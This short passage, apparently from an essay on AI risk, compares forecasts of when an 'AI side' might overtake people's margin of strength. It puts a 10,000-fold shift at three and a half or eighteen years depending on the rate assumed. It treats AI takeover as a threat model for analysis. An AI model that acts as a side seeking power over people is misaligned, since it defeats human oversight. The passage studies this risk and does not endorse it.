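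Both views can be correct about different years. People may have a hundredfold margin at one time, and the AI side may have one later. That shift requires a 10,000-fold change in relative strength, which would take about three and a half years at Epoch's rate and eighteen at Zhu's. A coalition deciding whether to act during that period would need a much better estimate than either camp thinks is needed.
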